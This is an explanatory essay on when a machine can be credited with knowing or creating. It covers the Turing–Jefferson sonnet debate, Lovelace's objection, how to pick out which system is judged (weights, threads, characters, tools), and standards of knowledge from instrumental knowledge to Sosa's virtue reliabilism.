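# When a machine can be credited with knowing and creating: cognitive integration, self-awareness and creativity

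## What it means to credit a machine with knowing and creating

To credit a machine with knowing or creating something is to treat its correct answer, or its new and valuable product, as its own doing rather than as luck or somebody else's work. People now do this casually when they say that a chatbot knows the rules of cricket or wrote a poem. Whether such talk is ever literally true is a question for epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of mind, and it took roughly its present form in England in 1949, during an argument about sonnets.

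### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

In his lecture *The mind of mechanical man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) set a condition for agreeing that "machine equals brain". A machine would have to compose a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", not by putting symbols together at random, and it would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse, though one could easily be built to signal such feelings.

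Jefferson set several conditions. The machine must write the poem because of thoughts and emotions it felt, not by chance, and it must know that it wrote the poem. A machine might meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a program could keep and use an accurate record of what it had written without feeling anything.

*The Times* covered the lecture and asked the Manchester computing laboratory for a response. Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, replied. He did not think anyone could "draw the line about sonnets", and joked that another machine would be the better judge of a machine's sonnet. *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves's history of the controversy, reports that Turing's copy of the lecture survives with the sonnet passage marked in pencil. Until late 1949 Turing had used chess as his example of an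 intellectual task for machines. The philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that people can specify the rules of chess completely. Gonçalves argues that this criticism and Jefferson's sonnet together pushed Turing from chess to conversation.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing called Jefferson's demand "the argument from consciousness" and gave two replies to it. The first was that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own. People avoid it in practice by what Turing called the "polite convention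 that everyone thinks".

Turing's other reply is that examiners ask questions to find out whether a student understands something or has merely "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner proposes a spring day instead, and the machine objects that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine that could answer like this an easy contrivance.

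Turing's charge of solipsism works only against someone who demands certainty. A critic can grant that behaviour is good evidence of thought in people, who share a kind of brain and a kind of upbringing, and still hold that it is weaker evidence in a machine. Turing's example of questioning a machine about a sonnet is the more useful half of his reply. To answer as his machine does, a system has to apply knowledge of metre, manners, Dickens and ordinary usage to a single line, which a recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not do. An examiner today would need to ask about a new poem, because Turing's paper has been on the web for decades and any recent chatbot has very probably trained on it.

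Turing also claimed less than people often assume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, he held that a machine able to sustain such a conversation gives us good grounds for supposing it intelligent, but he did not say that only such a machine could be intelligent. He accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness but didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering the question about machines.

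### Lovelace's objection

An older objection concerns originality. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and that it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate a truth. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computing pioneer, revived the remark in a 1949 book. According to Gonçalves, Turing began to discuss it under her name only after that.

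Lovelace allowed that the Engine might produce something new. In the same notes, she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could operate on. She also thought that people might feed it arbitrary laws and get numerical results they would not otherwise have thought to obtain. Her point seems to have been that any originality in the outcome belongs to the people, because they supply the rules that the Engine carries out.

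Some of Turing's answers to this are stronger than others. He remarked that nobody can be certain that their own "original work" did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known principles. This is fair, and anyone who wants a standard of originality that people meet and machines cannot has to address it. He also said that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. This is weak, because dice can surprise people too. He was more convincing when he argued that people see no merit in working out consequences because they tend to assume that whoever has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. If that were true, no mathematician would deserve credit for a proof.

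Turing's most important answer was that machines could learn. He proposed to build a program resembling a child's mind and educate it, partly by reward and punishment and partly by instruction in a language. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's phrase about doing what we know how to order fits such a machine badly, because nobody knew how to give the order. Learning alone does not settle whether the machine or its teacher deserves the credit for what the machine produces.

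Max Newman, who ran the Manchester laboratory, thought only experiment could decide the issue. According to the minutes of a seminar there in October 1949, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he said the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, the 1931 proof that any consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some statements undecided. That paper seemed to him to require "an original set of syntheses".

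### Result, credit and consciousness

Turing expected his critics to say that any surprise a machine produced was due to a creative act by the human and would "reflect no credit on the machine". He thought this objection led straight back to the argument from consciousness, and he dropped the subject too quickly. Someone may deny a machine credit for reasons unrelated to consciousness, for instance because a programmer had stored the answer in it.

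Three claims each need their own evidence: that a system produced a correct or new result, that the system deserves credit for that result, and that the system is conscious, meaning it has felt experience.

A machine can produce a good result without deserving credit for it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a giant table of every possible exchange. Its replies are excellent, but the intelligence in them belongs to whoever filled in the table. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, are a less clear-cut case. They sometimes do well on a test because the questions, or similar ones, were in the text they learned from, and their scores collapse when the questions are reworded. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such systems as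 right for the wrong reasons. It uses a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying capacity. Performance is evidence of competence, but other evidence can outweigh it. A system can also have the capacity and still perform badly because something unrelated interferes.

Consciousness doesn't guarantee credit either. A woman who picks the winning lottery numbers is conscious and correct, but she didn't know which numbers would win. Whether there can be credit without consciousness is disputed, and an example would beg the question against those who think it impossible. Ordinary judgement does at least distinguish the two. A spectator who says that a chess program found a brilliant move is not also saying that the program enjoyed finding it. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises research in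 which people rated minds on agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling and sensing). People typically grant machines some agency and hardly any experience, though they may be mistaken.

### Four terms

Knowing something means being right about it because of one's own ability. Two contestants in a pub quiz write "Canberra", one from memory and the other after tossing a coin between Canberra and Sydney. Both are correct, but only the one who remembered knew the answer. This is roughly the account philosophers call virtue reliabilism, which has stricter and looser rivals.

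Cognitive integration is cooperation among a system's processes, in which each can inform, check and correct the others. For example, a man thinks he sees a friend across the street, remembers that she is in Lisbon this week, looks again and finds that it is a stranger. His memory led him to correct his mistake. If he had known that she was in Lisbon but this had made no difference to what he thought he saw, his memory and eyesight would have been less well integrated.

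Self-awareness is a system's representation of itself, or of its own states, as its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) gives the example of someone who looks at an old photograph of themselves without realising who it is. They are aware of the person in the photograph but lack the thought "that's me". A driver who notices that she is getting sleepy and pulls over has a useful kind of self-awareness. The encyclopedia treats self-awareness as a form of consciousness. For machines, it is safer to leave that open and ask separately whether a system represents its own states and whether it feels them.

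Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is new and valuable. Paul and Stokes (2018), in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that the right kind of process must also have produced it. Suppose a cook knocks a jar of capers into a stew and the stew is wonderful. The dish is new and worth eating, but most people would hesitate to call the cook creative for it. They would hesitate less if the cook came up with good new dishes every week. Paul and Stokes add that anyone who calls a product creative is already judging how it was made, even if they didn't see it being made.

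### How a language model works, and how it becomes an agent

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached to it, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and code, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it:

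P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on trillions of words, the network can write by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process on the longer text.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer using information from the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to carry information about the class in this way. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and researchers can read and alter them while the model runs. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment that erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been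 using that information rather than merely carrying it.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train the model further on examples of requests and good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers. Many now also train it on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The familiar helpful assistant, with its name and manner, is largely a product of posttraining.

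A model by itself only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by placing it inside a program that acts on what it writes. When the model writes a search query or a piece of code in an agreed format, the program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, and new information is kept in that text or in notes that the agent saves to a file and reads later. The same weights may also be serving many other conversations that share none of those notes.

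Training a language model to predict the next word does not show that it cannot reason or know. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it does the redescription fallacy. People who make it mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and they ignore posttraining. Lovelace reasoned similarly, from how people set a machine up to a limit on what it can achieve. Taking fluent output at face value is the opposite mistake. Language models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so each case has to be investigated to find out which has happened.

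### The order of the judgement

Suppose an agent with a search tool and a calculator tells an engineer the correct safe load for a beam. To say whether "it" knew the answer, we first have to decide what "it" is. It could be, for example, the model alone, the agent with its tools, or the agent and the engineer who framed the question. The calculator's arithmetic is outside help if "it" is the model alone, but part of the system's own work in the other two cases.

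The standard of knowledge comes next because it determines what the tests have to show. A lenient standard may require only that the system reliably gets such loads right, while a stricter one may require that it could explain or defend the figure.

The next tests are of integration, such as whether anything else in the system would catch the error if the calculator returned a load heavier than the whole building. Tests of self-awareness follow, and they might examine whether the agent can tell a figure it looked up from one it guessed. Their importance depends on the standard being applied, since some accounts of knowledge require the knower to have a view of its own reliability and others do not. The results can also lead the judge to reconsider which system to assess. If the calculator did everything that mattered, the model alone was probably the wrong choice.

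A judge can decide whether a new design is creative only after these findings, because calling it creative means attributing it to an ability, and by this stage there is some evidence about which abilities the system has. The last step is to divide the credit. The engineer chose the problem, the developers trained the model, and other people wrote the handbooks it learned from, so even a system that deserves some of the credit for the beam will rarely deserve all of it.

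## Deciding which system is being judged

A woman planning a holiday tells a chatbot that her daughter is allergic to peanuts. Ten minutes later she asks where they should eat, and the chatbot advises against a satay restaurant because of the allergy. Did the chatbot know about the allergy? The trained weights didn't, because they stay fixed while people use them. The computer that produced the warning held the information for a few seconds, then moved on to other people's questions. The conversation is a better candidate for the knower, because the fact entered it and shaped a later answer. If she had asked for the capital of Australia, the weights would have been the better candidate, since they carry that fact into every conversation.

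Philosophers call the choice among such candidates the individuation problem. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe it as the problem of saying which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They add that even someone who treats a machine's beliefs as a useful fiction has to solve it, because that person must still say what the beliefs are being attributed to.

### Weights, machines and threads

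The philosopher David Chalmers has given the most detailed list of candidates for the system being judged. Beckmann and Butlin report that he wants the right candidate to meet five conditions. It should actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through a conversation, have apparent beliefs and desires that fit together, really have those beliefs and desires, and form a single system.

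Chalmers rejects the model, meaning the network's design together with its weights, for three reasons: it is an abstract object that could exist without anybody running it, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single description of its beliefs and desires fits. The third reason is weaker when judging knowledge, because a model that plays a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in another may draw on the same geography in both. The weights therefore remain a sensible candidate for general knowledge. Nothing else on the list is as stable, though the weights hold no record of what happens when people use them.

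A single running copy of a model on one machine at least does something. But operators spread a single conversation over several machines and run many conversations on each machine. The hardware persists, but at any moment it holds fragments of different people's conversations.

Chalmers's answer is the thread, a series of runs held together by memory, with each run receiving the history of the conversation from the run before. Chalmers's abstract for a Flatiron Institute seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which shares its title with a 2025 paper by Chalmers, describes the things we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". An online shopping basket is virtual in the same sense. Different computers may handle it from one click to the next, yet the customer finds the same items in it. A thread does not exist outside its conversation,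 so when the woman opens a new chat the next day, it has no record of her allergy unless the developers have added a memory that lasts between chats.

The same abstract credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense when interpreted as believing it. Chalmers offers this as a definition and takes no position on whether the beliefs are real, and the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* accordingly calls language models "at least quasi-agents". Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. A judge can use the notion to describe what a thread takes to be true without first settling whether it has a mind, but can't use it to show that the thread has beliefs in the sense a demanding account of knowledge requires.

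### Does anyone last through the conversation?

In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting partner in these conversations is an illusion. One step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Many models also send different pieces of text through different sub-networks. Birch argues that only a written record continues from step to step. He compares this with a medical practice where the patient sees a new doctor each time. Reading the notes does not turn the new doctor into the old one, however complete they are. Birch allows that something mental might happen within a single processing step, but denies that any one mind spans the steps.

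Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch is wrong to look inside a single machine. Their candidate is the character, the person-like figure with a recognisable manner and apparent beliefs. They hold that it exists in the exchange between user and model, so changing machines need not end it. They also think the doctors are a poor comparison, because two runs of the same weights are functional duplicates. If the second doctor had exactly the memories and dispositions of the first, it would be much less obvious that the patient had lost anything.

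Keeling and Street take their argument that characters are real from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a small shape called a glider travels across the board. It is far easier to predict the board by tracking the glider than by computing every cell. Dennett called such things real patterns and held that a system has beliefs if crediting it with them gives efficient and accurate predictions. Keeling and Street argue that characters meet this standard. Nobody can predict a chatbot's next reply by working through billions of multiplications, but a user who knows that the assistant believes the child is allergic can predict quite well what it will say about satay.

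Keeling and Street recognize that if successful prediction were enough, too many things would count as minds. When two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, each can predict the other's moves by thinking about what the Ruthless Queen or Cadenza the Bard wants. The characters are not two additional minds, because thinking about the players predicts the game at least as well and also accounts for what happens when somebody breaks character. Keeling and Street say that a chatbot has no such player behind it, since the model has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it produces.

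The user is not making it all up, either. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man named Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him on the island and that both try, without conferring, to predict what Wilson will do by thinking about Wilson's mind. Their predictions would have no reason to agree, because they could not correct them by watching the ball. But two users who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check by making the request.

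Keeling and Street claim only that the mindedness of characters is plausible if Dennett's account of belief is right, which is less than their title suggests, and they take no position on consciousness. Somebody who rejects Dennett's account can agree that characters are real patterns but deny that they are minds. The result is still useful for judging knowledge or creativity, because a candidate for credit needs stable dispositions that other people can test, and the character has those. A character prompted only with "You are a pirate" may not have them, and Keeling and Street concede that the instruction probably explains its behaviour well enough.

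### One conversation, three machines

Suppose that machines in New York, Texas and California, all running the same weights, produce three successive replies to the woman planning her holiday. She mentions the allergy before the first reply and receives the warning in the third.

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads and uses them when it processes later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links between the 101st token in the model Llama 3 70B and the hundred tokens before it. Some of the information these links carry isn't in the text. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began writing the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

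When a conversation moves to another machine, operators usually send only the text. The new machine reads it from the beginning and rebuilds the stored results. With the same weights, these are almost identical to the old ones, so even an unwritten plan to end on "rabbit" would come back. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this is one entity that the system periodically reconstructs or several in succession. Birch is right that no machine was present throughout, but the mention of the allergy in New York caused the warning in California through a dependable process. That is enough for a judge to treat the thread as one system that took in a fact and used it.

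The case changes if a different model runs in California, as happens when a service passes harder questions to a more expensive one. The new model has to build its own stored results with its own weights. It can read about the allergy in the text, but it can't inherit the plan for "rabbit" and might finish the couplet with "habit". Chalmers would still count one thread. Keeling and Street would count one character, provided the new model could carry it on faithfully. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds, because the change replaces all the belief-like and intention-like states at once. In practice, anything the participants have written down belongs to the thread, while an unwritten plan or a half-finished line of reasoning belongs only to the stretch that one model ran.

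A character can also change while the model stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted from its usual assistant character into a mystical figure that claimed to be conscious. They left the text alone and shifted only the stored results for the chatbot's own earlier words, by about 15 per cent towards the assistant. They then asked each version who it was ten times. All ten answers described the chatbot as a "ghost in the machine" before the edit and as a "language model" after it. If the transcript were the only link between steps, as Birch says, the edit should have made no difference. The experiment covers one model and one sort of conversation, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is elsewhere.

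Keeling and Street treat this kind of gradual drift as the same character changing, as people do between childhood and middle age, but think that a sudden change, such as one caused by a prompt that breaks the model's safety training, may replace one character with another. Beckmann and Butlin compare such a change with that of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head and whom people usually regard as the same man. They think it is defensible to call the result either the same individual or a second one. The mystical figure would still have access to the fact about the peanut allergy, so the thread is the safer choice of system to judge for facts learned in conversation. Knowledge of other facts may depend on the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the internal marker by which a model separates true claims from false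 ones can shift with the character it has adopted, though playing a historical figure seems to leave such markers mostly intact.

The same character also appears in thousands of threads at once. The copies share a profile of values and skills, supported by the same mechanisms in the weights, but they share no memory, so one may accept a piece of news that another has good reason to reject. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that several systems can have the same functional self and still count as separate systems. Telling one copy about the allergy therefore does not inform the rest.

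### Tools, notes and the extended mind

An agent's files and the program that runs it keep it working coherently, sometimes for weeks, and it can lose a great deal if somebody deletes a file or removes a tool. People have long asked whether the things a person relies on are parts of that person or only things they use, and the same question applies to agents.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. They imagined two people going to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and uses to record what he learns. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks.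 To avoid counting every book a person could consult as part of that person's mind, they pointed to four features of Otto's case. He uses the notebook constantly, can easily find the information in it, accepts what he reads without further thought, and wrote the information there because he had consciously accepted it. They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary.

Orestis Palermos proposed a different test in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension* (2014). By this test, two things form one cognitive system when they continuously affect each other, so that nobody can neatly separate what each contributes. Someone doing long multiplication on paper fits this well, because each figure written down changes the next step. Otto fits it less well, because his notebook doesn't change while he reads it.

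Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, applied these ideas to a machine. They put 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into a database outside OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 and called the result Digital Andy. An application converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the prompt with the question and an instruction to use them. The model then answers in the role of Clark. With its ordinary prompt and no passages, the model answered a question about Otto as if it were about a Germanic first name, but it identified him as the man with the notebook when the passages were supplied.

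Digital Andy does fairly well on Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions. The application consults the database for every question. The information is usually easy to get, but the application found a mention of Clark's cat, Lolo, only when it searched by paragraph rather than by whole section. The model also appears to rely on what it receives, since its answers about some of Clark's topics improved noticeably. Digital Andy fails the condition of earlier acceptance, because Clark wrote the passages and the model had never endorsed them. It also fails Palermos's test, because information goes from question to database to model to answer, and nothing the model writes affects what the application looks up.

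Smart and colleagues raised two worries of their own. The first was that the database might be redundant, because the bare model could also identify Otto once they told it to impersonate Clark. They concluded that this doesn't matter so long as the model really uses the retrieved text, just as Inga could choose to rely on a notebook even though she remembers the address. The second worry, which they took more seriously, was that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas in Digital Andy the application does all the looking up and then calls the model. One could equally say that the model is an extension of the application. They therefore denied that Digital Andy is an extended system, although they add in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that not all three agree about how much the point matters.

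Systems that start their own searches do better. In one design, the model drafts an answer, then searches and tries again if it assigned low probabilities to its own words. Many current agents also rewrite their queries after reading the results and save notes for later. The queries and results then influence each other, and an agent that reads back its notes comes closer to the fourth condition than Digital Andy does, because it wrote them itself. A strict reader of Palermos could still object that taking turns with a search engine isn't continuous.

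Another, simpler way to deal with Digital Andy is to judge the application, database and model together. The extended mind is controversial for people because a person has an obvious boundary at the skin. An engineered system has no such boundary, so we can count a database as one of its parts without a theory of mind. It is a separate question whether the parts cooperate well enough for the whole to know anything, since many accounts make integration a condition on knowledge. Even if the whole system deserves credit for the answer about Lolo, GPT-3.5 alone does not, because by itself it had no information that Clark owned a cat.

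### Teams, and people with machines

Developers increasingly run agents in teams. In the extreme case, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in 2026. A common task, messages, shared files and a program that assigns the work hold a team together, but its agents have no common memory. Each agent sees only what reaches its own thread, so one may go on relying on a step that another has already refuted. A team can also establish a result whose parts no single agent ever saw together, much as an accounts department can establish that a company is insolvent when each clerk has seen only one ledger. In that case, only the team could know the result. A team of ten agents that merely vote on an answer is closer to ten attempts by one system, particularly if they share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes.

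A person's exchange with a chatbot is more two-way than Otto's with his notebook, because each message depends on the one before it. But the chatbot, unlike the notebook, gives her information she has never accepted before. If she believes it automatically, as Otto believes his own notes, she meets one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions only because she is gullible. Her memory and purposes give the pair continuity, but the chatbot is not a stable part of it, since the company may replace the model overnight without her noticing.

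### Choosing a candidate and keeping to it

A workable rule is to start from the particular success and choose the smallest system that contains whatever explains why the answer was right rather than wrong, provided that the system lasts long enough to be tested again. Choosing the smallest system excludes the power station, which supports right and wrong answers equally. Requiring it to last excludes the machine in California, which had the allergy in its memory for a few seconds and can't be tested on it again. By this rule, the candidate for the allergy is the thread. For the capital of Australia it is the model, and the judge should test it in many fresh threads. For Lolo it is the whole of Digital Andy. For the safe load on the beam it is the agent with its calculator, unless the answer was right mainly because of how the engineer put the question, in which case the candidate includes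 the engineer too.

The rule won't settle every case, because people will disagree about what explains a success, especially when a model used a tool it might have managed without. Running the task again with the tool switched off will often help.

Once the judge picks a candidate, every later test must use the same one. Suppose that an agent with a search engine answers 95 of 100 medical questions correctly, and that the bare model, tested separately, is good at saying when it is unsure. These results do not show that either system is both reliable about medicine and aware of its own limits. The agent may be confident about whatever its search returns, and the bare model may get half the questions wrong. Switching candidates can also deny a machine credit it deserves, as when a critic says that a chatbot cannot have known about the allergy because its weights never change. A judge who changes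 the candidate must run the earlier tests again on the new one.

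## Choosing a standard of knowledge

If you ask a chatbot whether platypuses are mammals, it will correctly say yes. The fact comes from the model's weights, so the model is the system whose knowledge is in question. Whether it knows the fact depends on the standard of knowledge we use. Standards range from ones a pocket calculator could meet to ones many people would fail.

### Reliable true answers

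In January 2026, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued for one of the least demanding standards, called instrumental knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if its answer is true, some state of the system guides the answer, and the system produces such answers reliably. The chatbot very probably qualifies. Researchers can look for a guiding state by altering the model's activations and seeing whether the answer changes. They can check reliability by rewording the question and by asking about bats, ducks and echidnas as well.

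Paul considers stricter demands anthropocentric because they turn features of human knowers into conditions that every knower must meet. The objection is fair against the claim that only creatures with eyes and ears can know things. It has less force against the demand that the knower's own ability explain the right answer, which applies to dogs and Martians as much as to people. Without that demand, even Blockhead, a machine that looks up its replies in a giant table, seems to qualify as a knower, because a table entry guides each answer and the answers are reliably good.

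In an earlier article, Paul and Ilker Yildirim credited language models with instrumental knowledge, taking the models' appropriate answers as evidence that they infer the structure of a task. *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, objected that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. A map of the London Underground, for example, contains a great deal of correct information, but nobody thinks it knows the way to Paddington. The comparison suits a bare network better than it suits an agent that looks things up, acts on what it finds and corrects its mistakes.

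### Belief and justification

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of Mary, who believes there are five oranges on the table because she has counted them. They also asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. Asked to explain step by step, it defined mammals, listed the features platypuses share with them and added that platypuses do not fit the definition in every respect. These steps were correct, so they concluded that the model knew the fact by this standard. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a model can write a sound explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers could also justify an answer by tracing it to training text that plainly states the fact.

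The same model, Llama, failed a different standard. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief, but that nothing counts as a belief unless it belongs to a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues make this a strict rule by requiring that the model also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. When tested on the claim that platypuses are mammals, Llama gave the required answer that they have fur. But its answers also included that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

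This standard seems too harsh. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, which is why proofs are useful. Fierro and colleagues take a looser standard from J. L. Austin, which requires only that the relevant consequences are probably right. Llama met this standard, since most mammals do not lay eggs.

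In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have a justified true belief and still be right by luck. Suppose a chatbot with a search tool looks up the platypus in a reputable online encyclopedia, where a prankster has just swapped the platypus and echidna entries. The chatbot reads that the animal is a mammal and says so, citing the encyclopedia. Its answer is true only because echidnas happen to be mammals too. If the prankster had used the duck entry instead, the chatbot would have been wrong for what looked like an equally good reason.

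### Reliability and ability

Process reliabilism counts a true belief as knowledge if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer has reasons for it. A toddler can know her grandmother by sight without being able to say how, and by the same standard a chatbot would not have to explain its answer to know it.

The difficulty is deciding which process to assess. Suppose the chatbot is right 99 times in 100 about well-known mammals but only 70 times in 100 about animals in general. Its answer about the platypus belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A judge can't avoid it, but can at least state in advance the range of questions the system has to answer well. The prank is also a problem for process reliabilism, because looking things up in a reputable encyclopedia is normally reliable.

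Virtue reliabilism handles the prank by making knowledge depend on why the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes the best-known version, in which Ernest Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief. In the prank, the chatbot searched competently, but its answer was right by coincidence. When it answers the ordinary question from its weights, the answer is apt if a stable ability to recall or work out such facts explains why it is right. Many virtue reliabilists add that this ability must be integrated with the knower's other abilities.

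A shot can be apt even if it nearly failed. An archer still deserves credit for her bullseye if somebody almost drugged her before the competition, and a model can know about platypuses even if the company almost replaced it with a worse one. Sosa's account covers any performance with an aim, including a heartbeat, so the performer does not need to intend anything.

Jennifer Lackey objects to the view that knowledge is a success for which the knower deserves credit, and her objection matters for systems that learn nearly everything from other people's writing. A man called Morris gets off a train in Chicago, asks the first adult he sees for the Sears Tower and receives perfect directions. He now seems to know where the tower is, although he is right almost entirely because of the passer-by. If Morris deserves no credit and yet knows, the view is false. Sosa replies that partial credit is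 enough, as when a quarterback throws a touchdown pass that the whole team made possible. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows, and adds that knowledge requires only that we can attribute the success to the knower, not that we should praise him for it. Lackey answers that any notion of credit weak enough to include Morris will also include people who are right by luck.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but it gives no special reason to exclude machines. A chatbot that learned about platypuses from zoologists' writing is in much the same position as a woman who learned about them at school.

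Ordinary speakers may be more lenient than any of these philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by John Turri, who co-wrote the entry, using stories about beliefs from perception and memory. About 80 per cent of participants said that the person in the story knew, whether that person was right 90 per cent of the time or only 10 per cent. So when users say that a chatbot knows something, they may not be claiming that it is reliable.

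### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa calls apt belief "animal" knowledge and contrasts it with reflective knowledge, which also requires aptly grasping that one's belief is apt. In *The Virtue Epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa described an archer, Diana, who takes a long shot in the dark while drunk. If she hits the target through superb skill, the shot is apt but badly chosen, because it was so risky. According to *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the higher grade in Sosa's later work is "knowledge full well", which requires that an apt performance also be aptly guided.

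A chatbot could have animal knowledge that platypuses are mammals even if it answers every question about animals with the same confidence. For reflective knowledge, it would also have to be good at judging which questions it can answer, and use that judgement in deciding to answer this one.

*Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, a recent defence of this distinction, acknowledges that few philosophers have adopted it. Hilary Kornblith objects that reflecting on our beliefs does not make us more reliable, and doubts that it produces a superior kind of knowledge. Developers can measure whether a machine's estimates of its own reliability improve its answers. If a system declines questions it would have got wrong, people can rely on it more safely, whether or not this amounts to a second grade of knowledge.

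### What researchers thought in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half considered themselves philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. A few were both, and the rest were neither. Each respondent rated five definitions of knowledge from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

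| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that other notions cannot define | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief reached through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

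Both groups liked the virtue definition, and philosophers liked it best of all the definitions, but it isn't quite virtue reliabilism. Fierro and colleagues based it on Linda Zagzebski's work, which treats intellectual virtues as character traits that aim at truth. In their version for language models, only truthfulness may motivate the belief. They admit that nobody yet knows how to test a model for this.

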